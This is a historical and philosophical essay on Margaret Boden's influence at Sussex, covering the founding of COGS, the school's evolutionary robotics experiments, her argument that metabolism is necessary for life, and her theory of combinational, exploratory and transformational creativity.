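# Margaret Boden's influence on cognitive science, the philosophy of AI and the Sussex school

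## Boden and the school she helped to build at Sussex

Margaret Boden (1936–2025) was a British philosopher and cognitive scientist who worked at the University of Sussex from 1965. Cognitive science is the joint study of mind by psychology, philosophy, linguistics, neuroscience and computing. Boden's approach, computational psychology, used programs and the concepts of programming as theories of how minds work. Her books include *Artificial Intelligence and Natural Man* (1977), *The Creative Mind* (1990), which sets out a theory of creativity, and *Mind as Machine* (2006), a two-volume history of cognitive science. At Sussex she helped to start the Cognitive Studies Programme, an interdisciplinary teaching and research group. The programme grew into the School of Cognitive and Computing Sciences (COGS), and she became the school's first dean in 1987.

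Boden took a first in medical sciences at Newnham College, Cambridge, intending to become a psychiatrist, and then turned to philosophy. In those years she also joined the Cambridge Language Research Unit, where the philosopher Margaret Masterman led early work on machine translation. When the University of Birmingham offered her a philosophy post in 1959, Boden asked her former pathology supervisor whether to stay in medicine. He remarked that his wife's medical degree had been useful for getting a bigger mortgage, and Boden took the philosophy post. The philosopher Steve Torrance retells this story from the preface to *Mind as Machine* in *Remembering Margaret A. Boden*, the Cognitive Science Society's collection of tributes by colleagues.

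Boden spent 1962 to 1964 on a fellowship at Harvard's Center for Cognitive Studies, founded by the psychologists Jerome Bruner and George Miller. There she worked on computer models of thinking, using punched cards, and came across *Plans and the Structure of Behavior* (1960), by Miller, Eugene Galanter and Karl Pribram. The book describes behaviour as the carrying out of plans, which are nested lists of instructions much like a program. Its basic unit is a loop. Someone hammering a nail, for example, tests whether it is flush with the wood, hits it if it is not, and repeats this until it is. Boden later wrote that the book had changed her life. It offered a way to discuss purpose, the subject of her doctoral thesis on the psychologist William McDougall, without ruling out a mechanistic explanation. Torrance, then an undergraduate, remembers a paper she read to the Sussex Philosophy Society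 in 1968, "Intentionality in Machines". The title baffled him, at a time when hardly anyone on the campus had anything to do with computers.

### A program as a theory

A theory of the mind written in ordinary prose can have gaps that nobody notices, because readers fill them in from their own experience of seeing or deciding. A computer can't do this, so anyone turning the theory into a working program has to state what information the process starts from, what happens to it at each step, and what happens when a step fails. If the program then does the task, the theory is at least sufficient for it. Otherwise, the point where the program stalls is a fair guide to what the theorist left out.

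*Artificial Intelligence and Natural Man* put this case to readers who had never programmed, by working through existing programs. One was by Max Clowes, a Sussex colleague who studied how a computer might interpret line drawings of solid blocks. People see a cube where the paper holds only lines, and Clowes wanted to know what knowledge lets them do this. His collaborator Aaron Sloman explains the answer in a tribute (Sloman 2001) that he put online twenty years after Clowes's death and later enlarged. In an object with flat faces, an edge where two visible faces meet is either convex or concave, and it can change from one to the other only where another edge meets it. Only certain combinations of edges can meet at a corner. The procedure therefore labels each line, checks the labels at every junction against the list of possible corners, and discards any reading in which a line would have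 to be convex at one end and concave at the other. The remaining readings are solids that the drawing could depict. If none remain, the drawing shows an impossible object. The American engineer David Huffman developed the same scheme independently.

Clowes published this in 1971, and his acknowledgements include a small example of Boden's point. He thanked Jack Lang in particular, whose attempts to program earlier versions of the procedure had exposed deficiencies in Clowes's formulation of it.

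The same example shows the limits of the method. Sloman points to an arrangement of blocks that the Swedish artist Oscar Reutersvärd drew in 1934. People can tell that the figure is impossible, but Clowes's scheme cannot rule it out, because doing so takes a richer grasp of geometry. The program also relied on a list of possible corners that people had worked out for it. A program that gets the right answer shows that one set of steps is enough for the task. Psychologists have to find out by experiment whether people take those steps, so programmers could not do computational psychology alone.

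Nor was Boden chiefly a programmer. Mike Sharples, who later worked with her at Sussex, quotes an email in which she told him that she could not comment on "any of the technical stuff". What she did was explain what other people's programs implied for psychology and philosophy, and the 1977 book brought people into the field. Phil Husbands, whom she later appointed, first became interested in AI through it. A commenter on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports' *In Memoriam* page picked it up by chance in 1984 and went on to a research career in AI. These are the recollections of people who stayed, so they cannot show how many readers the book left cold, but they do show a route by which it worked. (Despite the "Man" of the title, Boden used "she" throughout as the indefinite pronoun. "One for the sisters", she told Torrance.)

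### From programme to school

Sussex received its charter in 1961 and organised itself into schools of study that cut across the usual departments. Arts and science students each took some courses from the other side, and Boden lectured as part of this scheme. The university was a more likely place than most for an experiment in mixing disciplines, though Boden did not start it.

In *Coevolution of Biological and Computational Sciences at Sussex*, Husbands and O'Shea write that AI research and teaching began at Sussex in the mid-1960s, in Stuart Sutherland's experimental psychology laboratory on the biology side of the campus. Sloman dates the beginning to around 1969, when Clowes joined that laboratory. The accounts may differ only over what counts as AI. Sloman also recalls a series of later meetings at which he, Clowes and the psychologist Keith Oatley tried to draft a manifesto for research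 joining AI, psychology, philosophy and linguistics. He does not mention Boden in his account of those meetings.

The Cognitive Studies Programme opened in 1974, according to Sloman, Husbands and O'Shea, and Pasha Parpia, a physicist who later took a degree there. Parpia names Boden, Clowes and Sloman as founders. Husbands and O'Shea add the psychologist Alistair Chalmers. They also mention a personal motive, presumably that Clowes and Sutherland found it hard to share a laboratory. The biologist John Maynard Smith used to speak of a "Clowes-Sutherland exclusion principle", after the rule in physics that forbids two identical particles from occupying the same state. The new group belonged to the School of Social Sciences and worked in prefabricated huts next to the refectory.

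The group stayed small for its first decade. Clowes left Sussex in December 1980 to work on computing in schools and died the following April. Boden became a professor in 1980 and dean of Social Sciences in 1985, which put her in a position to argue for the group inside the university. Torrance, a visiting lecturer in those years, writes in the Cognitive Science Society collection that she and Sloman argued for a computer science department with AI at the centre of its teaching and research, in a school that would also house the psychologists, linguists and philosophers who worked on the mind. The university agreed, and COGS opened in 1987.

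### What held the disciplines together

The philosopher Andy Clark describes the Sussex group he joined as philosophers, linguists, psychologists and computer scientists who talked to one another in the concepts of programming. When he applied for his first full-time teaching post in 1984, Boden chaired the committee, which offered him the job on condition that he learn to program. The condition makes sense given Boden's view of theories, because a philosopher who could not read a program could not tell what a colleague's theory claimed.

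The students were taught in the same spirit, though mostly through the work of people other than Boden. Clowes, Sloman and Steve Hardy built a teaching system called POP-11, which combined a programming language with on-line help and a library of exercises. Sloman describes the first-year course that used it, "Computers and Thought", as an optional, unassessed course for students of the humanities and social sciences. The teachers sat beginners at a terminal without first lecturing on the language, and let them draw pictures, generate sentences and alter half-working programs that someone else had written. Their theory was that people learn a programming language as they learn English, by using it. Clowes liked to open with a small puzzle-solving program and compare it to the students, who were also pursuing a goal by trial and error. If students asked whether this meant they were computers,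 the staff said yes, though far more intricate ones than any machine yet built. Sloman admits that the approach did not work for everyone. Some students found even minor errors so painful that the teachers almost had to drag them back to the terminal.

The school also had a shared "debugging room", named after the process of finding errors in programs, which gave people a place for unscheduled conversation. Torrance remembers people there studying printouts of code or talking to Boden, Sloman and well-known visitors. Sharples recalls conversations about artificial life and human creativity among people from five disciplines.

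The master's degree in Knowledge Based Systems, meaning programs that reason from a store of expert facts and rules, was a "conversion" course for graduates from other subjects and assumed no earlier training in the field. Parpia entered it in 1986 after years of using X-rays to study defects in crystals. The courses ranged from the philosophy of mind to computer vision, and his fellow students came from many disciplines. He then taught AI to Sussex psychologists, and from 1991 to 1994 he directed a new cognitive science programme at the University of Western Australia. Boden advised him by email on how to organise the teaching and bring in courses from other departments, and she travelled to Perth to put the case to the heads of department. This is the clearest example of her taking the Sussex arrangement to another university.

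Two other contributions were more distinctly Boden's. She ran seminars on the social implications of AI, which Sharples calls pioneering. And according to Blay Whitby, a former student who joined the staff, she insisted on the plural "Sciences" in the school's name. Whitby sees the plural as part of a deliberately inclusive policy, since the singular would have implied one science of mind served by the other disciplines. He recalls her hope that the school would help "redraw the map of knowledge", a phrase close to the "new map of learning" that the historian Asa Briggs had promised for Sussex as a whole.

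Ten years in, COGS had a real interdisciplinary core, with a good deal of ordinary specialist work around it. A guide to the school's research that Eglen and Noble (1997) compiled from a staff questionnaire gives a rough picture of the mix. It has entries for 58 people in four subject groups: computer science and AI, linguistics, philosophy, and psychology. The staff chose their own subject headings, and many chose headings outside their group. Boden, a member of the philosophy group, put herself under artificial life as well as philosophy of mind. Julie Rutkowska, who led a project on how infants learn to reach for things, appears under artificial life, philosophy of mind and three branches of psychology. But Matthew Hennessy, James Riely and Dusko Pavlovic appear only under headings such as logic and the semantics of programming languages, and could have worked in any computer science department.

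### Whom Boden hired, taught and worked beside

Tributes tend to run together everyone who passed through Sussex. Boden's part in their careers varied a great deal.

Boden chaired the panel that appointed Clark in 1984. In 1988, as dean of COGS, she chaired the panel that appointed Husbands as a junior lecturer in AI, and he later helped to build the school's robotics research. Clark credits her with hard criticism as well as encouragement to break with expectations. Husbands learned only years later that some of his invitations to speak and publish had come through her recommendations.

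Boden taught Whitby when he was a postgraduate in philosophy in 1979 and passed on her interest in AI, then a little-known subject. When he applied for a lectureship at another university, she telephoned, without telling him, to say that it could not find a better candidate, but the university appointed someone else. Boden also supervised Paul Hodgson's doctorate. Hodgson wrote programs that generated jazz.

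The others were colleagues. Sloman was a co-founder with a research programme of his own. Alan Frisch recalls in a comment on Leiter Reports that he came from North America in 1983 to a post in the Cognitive Studies Programme, stayed at Boden's house in Brighton until he found somewhere to live, and worked alongside her for three years. Torrance had begun as a philosophy undergraduate at Sussex in 1965, the year Boden arrived, and came back for a couple of years in the mid-1980s to teach AI, lodging with her during the week. Before Sharples became a colleague, Boden was the external examiner of his Edinburgh doctorate in 1984 and demanded revisions, including a clearer account of the psychologist Jean Piaget's contribution to education. Sussex made him a lecturer in AI later that year, but he does not say in his tribute that she was involved in the appointment.

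The programme's most famous researcher was Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks. Hinton's *Curriculum Vitae* (2015) lists a research fellowship in the Cognitive Studies Programme from January 1976 to September 1978, straight after his doctoral years at Edinburgh. His work there, however, built on that of Sloman and Clowes rather than Boden. Sloman records that Hinton worked briefly on POPEYE, Sloman's computer vision project, which tried to extend some of Clowes's ideas. The Science Research Council had funded it on condition that Clowes act as an adviser. Hinton also showed how to replace the all-or-nothing labels in Clowes's labelling scheme with probabilities, so that a program could still interpret a drawing with lines missing. Boden helped to found the group that gave Hinton a post, but there is no sign that she directed his research,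 and she should get no credit for it.

### Was it the first, and was it hers?

The British Academy, of which Boden was a fellow, says in its profile that she helped to develop "the world's first academic programme in cognitive science". The profile gives no date or comparison, and the claim depends heavily on what counts as a programme. If a research centre counts, Sussex was not first, because Harvard's center, where Boden learned the subject, was already running when she went there in 1962. Edinburgh's School of Epistemics, an interdisciplinary venture in the study of knowledge, is a harder case. It is usually dated to 1969, and Hinton was working there for a doctorate in AI from 1972. The Program in Cognitive Science at the University of California, San Diego, existed by October 1978, when Hinton moved to it from Sussex, and may have been older.

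In 1974 Sussex began teaching undergraduates about the mind through psychology, linguistics, philosophy and AI together, with programming as the shared tool. It was among the earliest universities in the world to do so, but showing that it was the first would require a survey of rival courses, which nobody seems to have made. The label "cognitive science" is also hard to apply, since Sussex called its venture "cognitive studies" and the other phrase had only just come into use.

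The contributors to the Cognitive Science Society collection differ in emphasis on who created COGS. Whitby calls the school largely Boden's creation. Clark writes that she "leveraged" a small group into a major division of the university, and Sharples attributes the change to her passion and determination. Torrance credits Boden and Sloman jointly, and Husbands credits "she and colleagues". All five were writing in Boden's memory. Torrance's decision to name Sloman deserves extra weight because memorial tributes don't encourage writers to share out the credit, and because he was there while Boden and Sloman were making their case.

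Credit is easier to assign by period than by person. Clowes, Sloman and Chalmers founded the 1974 programme with Boden, and its distinctive teaching came from Clowes, Sloman and Hardy. Clowes had died by 1987, when the group, which had worked in huts, became a school with its own dean. That change took persuasion and standing in the university. Boden, who was already dean of Social Sciences, did the most to bring it about, with Sloman as her chief ally. The University of Sussex's *Obituary* (2025) gives her "a central role" in establishing both the programme and the school, which is about right. Calling the school "largely her creation" is defensible if it refers to the institution, but too generous if it includes the ideas and methods the school inherited.

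### After COGS

COGS lasted sixteen years. In 2001 the vice-chancellor, Alasdair Smith, proposed reorganising the whole university, and the changes took effect in September 2003. Sussex had previously spread its disciplines across several schools. Under the new structure it placed each department in one school, offered undergraduates single-subject degrees, and left breadth to elective courses. COGS could hardly survive this change, because its members came from four disciplines, and its philosophers and psychologists belonged to subject groups that extended into other schools. Computing and AI passed to what became the Department of Informatics. The University of Sussex's *Unit-level environment template (REF5b)*, a statement for the 2021 national research assessment, describes that department as continuing the former school's interdisciplinary research, though the university had good reason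 to claim this because funding depends on the document.

The initials survived in the Centre for Cognitive Science, which dates from the same year and is still called COGS. The University of Sussex says on its website that the centre brings together people from AI, psychology, linguistics, neuroscience and philosophy, encourages new research groups that cut across departments, and helps to run an interdisciplinary programme within several undergraduate degrees. The centre does much of what the school did, but without its own dean and subject groups. As dean, Boden had chaired the panel that hired Husbands.

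Sussex has also named a doctoral scholarship in informatics and an annual lecture in interdisciplinary AI after her. The computer vision researcher Lourdes Agapito gave the lecture in April 2026, as Kossowska (2026) reports in *Margaret Boden Annual Lecture in Interdisciplinary AI*. That June the centre held a day of talks on Boden's work. The programme in *Celebrating the life and work of Professor Margaret Boden* (Bowes, 2026) listed Sharples among the morning's speakers, Torrance and Whitby on video, and Clark on the closing panel.

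## Artificial life and evolutionary robotics at Sussex

Boden was interested in lifelike machines before she was interested in programs. In 1951, as a teenager, she visited the Festival of Britain, where the neurophysiologist Grey Walter was exhibiting his mechanical tortoises, small wheeled robots with simple sensors and a few electronic components in place of neurons. They reacted to a light and to one another, and occasionally stopped to recharge their batteries. Husbands writes in *Memories of Maggie Boden* that the thinking behind the robots struck her as much as the robots did. Grey Walter hoped to understand living things better by building machines with some of the same properties. Artificial life (A-Life), a field that got its name only in the 1980s, has the same aim.

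The typical programs of the early Cognitive Studies Programme, such as Clowes's procedure for interpreting line drawings, applied rules that a person had written out. Husbands, whom Boden's panel appointed in 1988, brought a different method. His Edinburgh doctorate was on evolutionary algorithms, which search for a solution by repeatedly keeping the better candidates in a population and varying them. Hardly anyone in Britain knew of them at the time. A few weeks after he arrived, Boden, who already knew something about them, walked into his office and asked him to explain the difference between two types. He covered the blackboard with diagrams and equations, and she made him go back and put each equation into plain English.

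Husbands applied the method to robots with Inman Harvey and Dave Cliff. *Issues in Evolutionary Robotics* (Harvey, Husbands and Cliff, 1993) argued that designing a robot's control system by hand becomes prohibitively difficult as the system grows more complex, because the designer has to foresee how every part will affect the others. Someone who evolves the controller only needs a way to score what the whole robot does.

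### From genome to behaviour

In *Seeing the Light*, Harvey, Husbands and Cliff (1994) describe how they did this with a real camera in a real room. Their robot, a cylinder 15 centimetres across, hung from an overhead gantry. Motors moved it around an arena as if it had two wheels, and a rotating mirror reflected its surroundings into the camera. A computer could return the robot to its starting place after each trial, so the machine could run unattended for long periods.

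Each candidate controller began as a genome in two parts. One part fixed the size and position of three circular patches in the camera's view. The controller received only the average brightness of each patch, on a scale from 0 to 15. The other part specified a small neural network, including the number of units between sensors and motors and the excitatory and inhibitory connections among them. A computer built the network and let it drive the robot in four trials of about 25 seconds, each from a different starting direction. It recorded the robot's position 20 times in each trial and calculated a score from the distances. Only the worst of the four scores counted, so a controller could not succeed through one lucky start.

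Testing a population of 30 took about an hour and a half. The program then copied the best genome unchanged into the next generation. It bred the other 29 from pairs of parents, favouring high scorers and making about three random changes to each new genome, before the tests began again.

The researchers partly guided the evolution themselves. After two runs from random genomes had made little progress in 15 generations, they watched 30 random controllers at work, picked one that behaved in a vaguely interesting way, and filled the starting population with copies of it. Two runs from that population produced good controllers in fewer than ten generations. The researchers also made the tasks harder in stages, starting with a white strip 150 centimetres wide and moving on to one 22 centimetres wide.

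For a later task they fixed a white paper triangle and a white paper rectangle to a dark wall, each 21 centimetres wide and 29.5 high. A controller gained points for approaching the triangle and lost them for approaching the rectangle. The run started from the population that had succeeded at the narrow strip task. After about 15 generations, the best controllers approached the triangle rather than the rectangle from all four starting positions.

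Harvey and colleagues traced how the best network told the triangle from the rectangle. It used only two of the three patches. The robot turned on the spot when both were dark, and it also turned when both were bright. It drove straight ahead only when one particular patch was bright and the other was dark. Near the edge of the rectangle, both patches turned bright and the robot turned away. Both could also turn bright near the triangle, but because of the triangle's shape, a slight turn darkened the second patch again and the robot carried on.

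Unlike Clowes's program, which contained a list of possible corners, this network had no such list and no obvious description of a triangle. In *Knowledge-Based Vision and Simple Visual Machines*, Cliff and Noble point out that most work on machine vision emphasises internal representations of what the machine sees. They found it hard to say whether evolved systems had any, because the field had no working definition of a representation.

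The experiment shows that the task requires little machinery if the robot can move and look again. Saying that the robot recognised triangles would overstate the result. The controller came from one run, with white shapes in a dark arena, and Harvey and colleagues say that their samples were too small for statistics.

### Thompson's chip

In the gantry experiments a computer simulated the artificial neurons. Adrian Thompson, also at COGS, evolved the electronics directly. Thompson (1996), in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, used a chip whose logic cells a computer can rewire by loading a new pattern of bits. A genome of 1,800 bits configured a block of 100 cells. The circuit had to distinguish tones of 1 and 10 kilohertz by holding its output at five volts for one and zero for the other.

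Thompson gave the circuit no clock, although one would have made the task easy by letting the circuit time the waves. The cells react in a few nanoseconds, roughly a hundred thousand times faster than the waves they had to distinguish, and many people thought the task impossible.

Each of the 50 circuits in a generation received ten half-second tones in random order, and its score depended on the difference between its average outputs for the two frequencies. The best of the random starting circuits produced a constant five volts whatever the input. At generation 220, the best circuit more or less copied its input. By generation 3,500, the output looked right on an oscilloscope apart from rare spikes, which disappeared around generation 4,100. The 5,000 generations took two to three weeks to run, while Thompson worked on something else.

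Thompson then held cells at constant values to find out which mattered, and only 32 did. Some of the 32 had no wired path to the output, yet the circuit performed worse without them, in one case much worse. He suspected that they affected their neighbours through the power-supply wiring or by electromagnetic coupling. Engineers normally design out such effects because they can analyse a circuit on paper only if its parts interact in known ways. Thompson's scoring method did not restrict how the parts interacted, so the run could produce a circuit that an engineer would not have considered.

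### Controllers that worked in only one place

A circuit that depends on the fine physical detail of its chip may not work elsewhere. Thompson's circuit worked perfectly over the ten-degree range in which it had evolved, but began to make errors when he warmed or cooled it beyond that. He also loaded the final population into another region of the same chip. The best circuit's score fell by about 7 per cent, but another member of the population came within 0.1 per cent of perfect, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance. Thompson used only one chip in the 1996 paper, although popular retellings say the circuit failed on a second. He expected trouble on other chips, and proposed testing future circuits on about ten at once, at different temperatures.

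The gantry robot had similar problems. Controllers that worked by day did badly under artificial light at night, and vice versa, until the researchers screened the arena from daylight. Other controllers chased spots of reflected light along the walls.

Simulation was attractive because trials with real robots are slow, but it widened the gap between test and use. The roboticist Rodney Brooks had warned that programs developed on simulated robots would almost certainly fail on real ones. In *Noise and The Reality Gap*, Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey tested whether adding random error to the simulated sensors and motors would help. They built a simulation from measurements of a Khepera, a two-wheeled robot less than six centimetres across, and used it to evolve controllers for two tasks, avoiding obstacles and finding a lamp. The simulation had either no noise, the amount measured on the real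 robot, or double that amount. They did five runs for each combination of task and noise level, 30 in all. Then they loaded the controllers into the real robot and scored out of ten how closely its behaviour matched the simulation.

The measured amount of noise gave the best match on both tasks. For obstacle avoidance, the average score was 8.0, compared with 6.2 without noise and 6.8 with double noise. For finding the lamp, it was 7.8, compared with 5.6 without noise and 5.4 with double noise.

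Individual failures help to explain the pattern. One controller from the noise-free runs had scored well by always turning exactly ninety degrees, which took it around the simulated room without a collision. The real robot's turns varied slightly, and because the network was blind on one side, the robot hit things. A lamp-seeking controller from the double-noise runs relied on the extra noise to push its sensor readings over a threshold. On the real robot, it jittered from side to side and hardly advanced.

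The evidence is modest, because the researchers assigned the marks using their own judgement and the Khepera is easier to simulate than most robots. Jakobi and colleagues still expected that robots with richer senses would have to evolve in the real world. Jakobi later got further by using heavily randomised simulations. The gantry controllers he evolved this way could tell a triangle from a square and still worked on the real machine.

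### Boden on what it takes to be alive

Boden's own contribution to artificial life was philosophical. In 1996 she edited *The Philosophy of Artificial Life*, a collection that brought together enthusiasts such as Christopher Langton, who named the field, and biologists such as John Maynard Smith. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad found the volume thought-provoking, and in *Lively fights of fancy* he welcomed Maynard Smith's short chapter for reminding readers that real organisms may still have more to teach than artificial ones.

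In *Is Metabolism Necessary?* (1998; shorter version 1999), Boden disputed "strong A-Life", the claim that a creature existing only inside a computer could literally be alive. The botanist Tom Ray believed this of the creatures in his system Tierra, strings of code that copy themselves, compete for memory and evolve. Langton thought it possible because, in his view, life depends on how matter is organised, not on what the matter is. Many of the properties usually listed as characteristic of life seem to fit this view. Reproduction, for example, can be described as copying, and evolution as copying with variation and selection. Metabolism is the obvious exception, so Boden asked what the word means.

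In the weakest sense, metabolism means depending on energy. Ray's creatures meet this definition because they vanish when the computer loses power. A stricter definition requires each individual to have its own supply of energy and use it up in acting. Grey Walter's tortoises meet it because they carried real batteries, but a simulated animal whose energy is a number in memory does not. Biologists use a still stronger sense, in which an organism uses energy to build and repair its own body, and does so by taking in matter, storing fuel and disposing of waste. The tortoises do not metabolise in this sense, because someone else had to build them.

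Boden's argument rests on this biological sense. A living thing must metabolise, which means it must make and maintain its own physical body through chemical exchanges with its surroundings. A virtual creature has no such body, and a program can at most simulate the exchanges, so no virtual creature is alive. Harnad has made a similar point by comparing virtual life to a virtual furnace, which isn't hot.

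Boden applied the argument to work by her own colleagues. Cliff co-wrote a Sussex report on *Creatures*, a computer game whose animals, the norns, had simulated genes, a brain of about 1,000 artificial neurons and a body chemistry of 255 imaginary substances. The game's main designer, Steve Grand, regarded norns as a primitive form of life. Boden disagreed, because they contained "no actual glucose, and no actual metabolism". She also considered the robots in *Explorations in Evolutionary Robotics*, by Cliff, Harvey and Husbands. Such robots use real energy and respond to real surroundings, but they don't produce or maintain themselves, and by her definition they don't have bodies. She allowed that people might one day make living things from an unfamiliar chemistry.

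Boden herself raised the best objection, that the list of vital properties can change. Many biologists now count evolution as a criterion of life because it explains so much, although a single oak tree doesn't evolve. If they can add a criterion on theoretical grounds, perhaps they can also remove metabolism, which may just be the way life happens to work on Earth. Langton had already raised the more general worry that all known organisms share a common descent, so a feature they all have could be an accident of history.

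Boden answered that there were scientific reasons to add evolution but none to drop metabolism, which looked more central after advances in biochemistry. She thought the only motive for dropping it was a prior belief that life is purely a matter of abstract organisation, which was the point in dispute.

This is the weakest part of her case. Biochemists study organisms on Earth, so their findings cannot settle what unrelated life would need. A defender of strong A-Life can also say that Boden begs the question, since her premise already rules out virtual life. Her argument from physics is stronger. Any organised body tends towards disorder, and a living one has to keep using energy to stay organised. That explains why creatures with bodies need metabolism, but it does not prove that everything alive must have a body.

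### Seth on consciousness and living matter

Anil Seth, a neuroscientist who directs the Sussex Centre for Consciousness Science, has since made a related argument. In January 2026 the magazine Noema published his prize-winning essay "The Mythology of Conscious AI", in which he argues that consciousness is more likely to be a property of life than of computation. He sets out the case at greater length in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*. He argues against computational functionalism, the view that the right computations are enough for consciousness, whatever hardware carries them out.

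Seth replies that brains may depend on processes that are not computations in the standard sense, such as continuous electromagnetic fields and the free diffusion of chemicals. He adds that some biological functions, such as metabolism, need particular materials. He proposes that only living systems are conscious, though perhaps not all of them. He argues that a conscious machine might have to be much more like an organism than today's computers are, but he does not claim to have shown that such a machine is impossible.

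Seth defended this position at Sussex in the summer of 2026, at a conference that followed the day of talks in Boden's memory. The New World's *Sorry Geoffrey Hinton, but AI isn’t conscious* reports that he said living systems have "skin in the game" because they actively maintain themselves. The neuroscientist Kevin Mitchell raised the difficulty that even if some differences between neurons and silicon matter, others may not, and it is unclear which ones do.

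Boden and Seth both emphasize how organisms maintain themselves, but Boden was asking what it takes to be alive. To reach Seth's conclusion from hers, one has to add that only living things can be conscious, and she was wary of that step. In 2009 she allowed that life might "make room" for mind, but thought that more was needed to show that mind strictly requires life. The resemblance also does not show that Seth got his argument from her. Both discuss autopoiesis, or "self-making", the theory of the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela that a living system continually produces its own parts and boundary. Boden accepted much of that theory, but not its claim that every living thing, even an amoeba, has cognition.

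### Boden's part in the tradition

Among the people involved in artificial life and robotics at Sussex, Michael Wheeler was the most clearly influenced by Boden. She supervised his doctoral thesis, *The Philosophy of Situated Activity* (1996), and thanked him for comments on her metabolism paper. He also contributed to the proceedings of a 1997 European conference on artificial life, which Husbands and Harvey edited. Wheeler is now a professor at Stirling, known for using Martin Heidegger's philosophy to interpret cognitive science.

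Josh Bongard took a master's degree at Sussex and then a doctorate in Zurich, though there is no sign that Boden taught him. In 2006 he and two colleagues at Cornell described a four-legged robot that built a model of its own body and used it to find a new way of walking after losing part of a leg. In 2020 he and others used an evolutionary algorithm to design tiny bodies in simulation, then built them from living frog cells. These "xenobots" metabolise, but the frog cells already had that ability.

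Evolution has become a specialist method in robotics. In 2025 and 2026 engineers more often train controllers by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a network in response to rewards over many trials, usually in simulation. They commonly vary the simulated friction, weight and sensor error at random so that the controller will still work on a real machine. Jakobi and colleagues studied this problem of moving from simulation to reality with their three levels of noise. Evolutionary algorithms remain useful where it is hard to calculate which small change would improve a design, as with the shape of a robot's body.

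The International Society for Artificial Life gave Boden its lifetime achievement award in 2016. ISAL (2016) describes the award as recognising people who have made profound contributions and influenced many others, but gives no reasons specific to her. Bongard won two of the society's other awards that year, one for the 2006 paper. Harvey had received the lifetime award in 2015, according to the Santa Fe Institute.

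The research papers are better evidence of Boden's influence. *Seeing the Light*, Thompson's paper and *Noise and The Reality Gap* neither cite nor thank her, but they acknowledge funding from the institution she had helped to build. COGS funded Thompson's work and gave Jakobi a postgraduate bursary, and a university grant paid for the first work on the gantry. The school was supporting people who had moved a long way from the hand-written programs of its early years. Whitby recalls in the Cognitive Science Society collection that the roboticists revered her. The school had an experimental mobile robot called "Maggie", in purple, her favourite colour.

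Boden therefore did more to support evolutionary robotics at Sussex than to create it. She chaired the panel that hired one of its leaders, made an effort to understand his methods, and told researchers in the field plainly that their creations were not alive. Harvey, Husbands, Cliff, Thompson and Jakobi developed the methods and ran the experiments.

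## The three kinds of creativity and who took them up

Boden's colleagues did most of the work on evolutionary robotics at Sussex, but she developed the theory of creativity herself. In *The Creative Mind* (1990, second edition 2004) she asked how people think of things they have never thought of before, and whether programming concepts can help explain it.

In *Creativity in a Nutshell*, the introduction to the second edition, Boden counts an idea or artefact as creative if it is new, surprising and valuable. She gives "new" two senses. A P-creative idea (P for "psychological") is new to the person who has it. An H-creative idea (H for "historical") is one that, as far as anyone knows, nobody has had before. If a girl of twelve who has never read *Macbeth* compares sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve, her idea is P-creative but not H-creative, because Shakespeare had it first.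 Boden wanted to explain how people come up with ideas, so she concentrated on P-creativity and left questions of priority to historians.

Boden's three kinds of creativity correspond to three kinds of surprise. Combinational creativity means joining familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as William Harvey did when he described the heart as a pump. The result is surprising because it was unlikely, though nobody thought it impossible, like an outsider winning the Derby. There must also be a link between the ideas that people can follow once they have seen it.

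Exploratory creativity takes place inside a conceptual space, a structured style of thinking that people usually pick up from their culture. Tonal music, the limerick and a theory of chemistry are all examples. The rules of the space determine which ideas are possible, and the explorer finds possibilities that nobody had noticed. The space of noughts and crosses is so small that people have made every possible move countless times, while chess is practically inexhaustible. A street artist in Leicester Square is exploring when they discover that a familiar sketching style can catch the hint of a smile. Mozart, Crick and Watson were also exploring most of the time.

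Transformational creativity means changing the rules of the space. Boden's standard example is the chemist Friedrich von Kekulé. Under the old rule that organic molecules are strings of carbon atoms, benzene could not be a ring. Kekulé closed the string into a ring, which gave chemists aromatic chemistry to explore. *Creative computing* (Irwin, 1995), an interview, gives Kepler's elliptical orbits as another of her examples. Such ideas are the most surprising, because nobody could have had them under the old rules.

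### Generating ideas and judging them

Boden (2009), in *Computer Models of Creativity*, argued that combination is the hardest of the three kinds of creativity for a computer, though most people would guess it is the easiest. A program can pair up stored concepts endlessly, but few of the pairs will be worth having, and picking those out takes general knowledge that people acquire without noticing. Irwin describes how a story-writing program without this knowledge, Tale-Spin, let Henry Ant drown in a river beside his good friend Bill Bird, because the programmer had forgotten to specify that people notice what happens near them.

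The best combinational program Boden knew was JAPE, which made punning riddles. Its designers gave it templates for nine types of joke and a network of more than 30,000 items that recorded the sound, spelling, grammar and meaning of words. One of its riddles was "What do you call a strange market? A bizarre bazaar." Boden rated the jokes good enough for a Christmas cracker.

Programs did better at exploration, provided that someone could state the rules of the style. Galleries around the world exhibited pictures by Harold Cohen's drawing program AARON, and Cohen considered it a better colourist than he was. But a program's designers may supply the most important feature of the space it explores. The BACON programs rediscovered Boyle's law and Ohm's law from old experimental data, after their designers had told them to look for mathematical relationships. Boden acknowledged that the greater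 achievement of the original scientists was to ask whether nature had any mathematical patterns to find.

For transformational creativity, Boden looked to evolutionary algorithms that alter a program's own rules. Karl Sims's graphics program (1991) showed twelve images at a time, and a person picked one or two to breed from. It could nest one whole image-making program inside another, so a picture might look nothing like its parent. Boden thought it almost too transformational, because it could not keep to any style for long. The sculptor William Latham allowed only small changes, and got images he could not have imagined but that still looked like his own work.

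In both cases a person did the choosing, which Sims could not automate because he did not know which visual properties to favour. Boden thought that changing the rules was relatively easy, and that the real difficulty was that people can seldom state their aesthetic values clearly enough for a program to apply them. She made an exception for fields with clear criteria, such as the design of drug molecules, where evolutionary programs could already score their own results.

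Boden considered whether a computer could "really" be creative a separate, philosophical question. She told Irwin that she would rather not take a side, but that if forced to, she would say no, for moral and political reasons. In her view, a truly creative computer would have desires and interests, and people would have to decide whether to respect them.

### Wiggins's three sets of rules

Critics complained that Boden's theory lacked detail, and the computer scientist Geraint Wiggins set out to supply some. In *A preliminary framework for description, analysis and comparison of creative systems* (2006), Wiggins starts with a universe of all possible ideas and adds three sets of rules. R determines which ideas belong to the conceptual space, T is the creator's method of searching, and E measures the value of what the search finds. Boden had not separated R from T. Wiggins illustrates the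 difference with an expert organist, who can harmonise a Bach-style chorale at first sight, and a student struggling to do it for the first time. The two may share R while having very different T.

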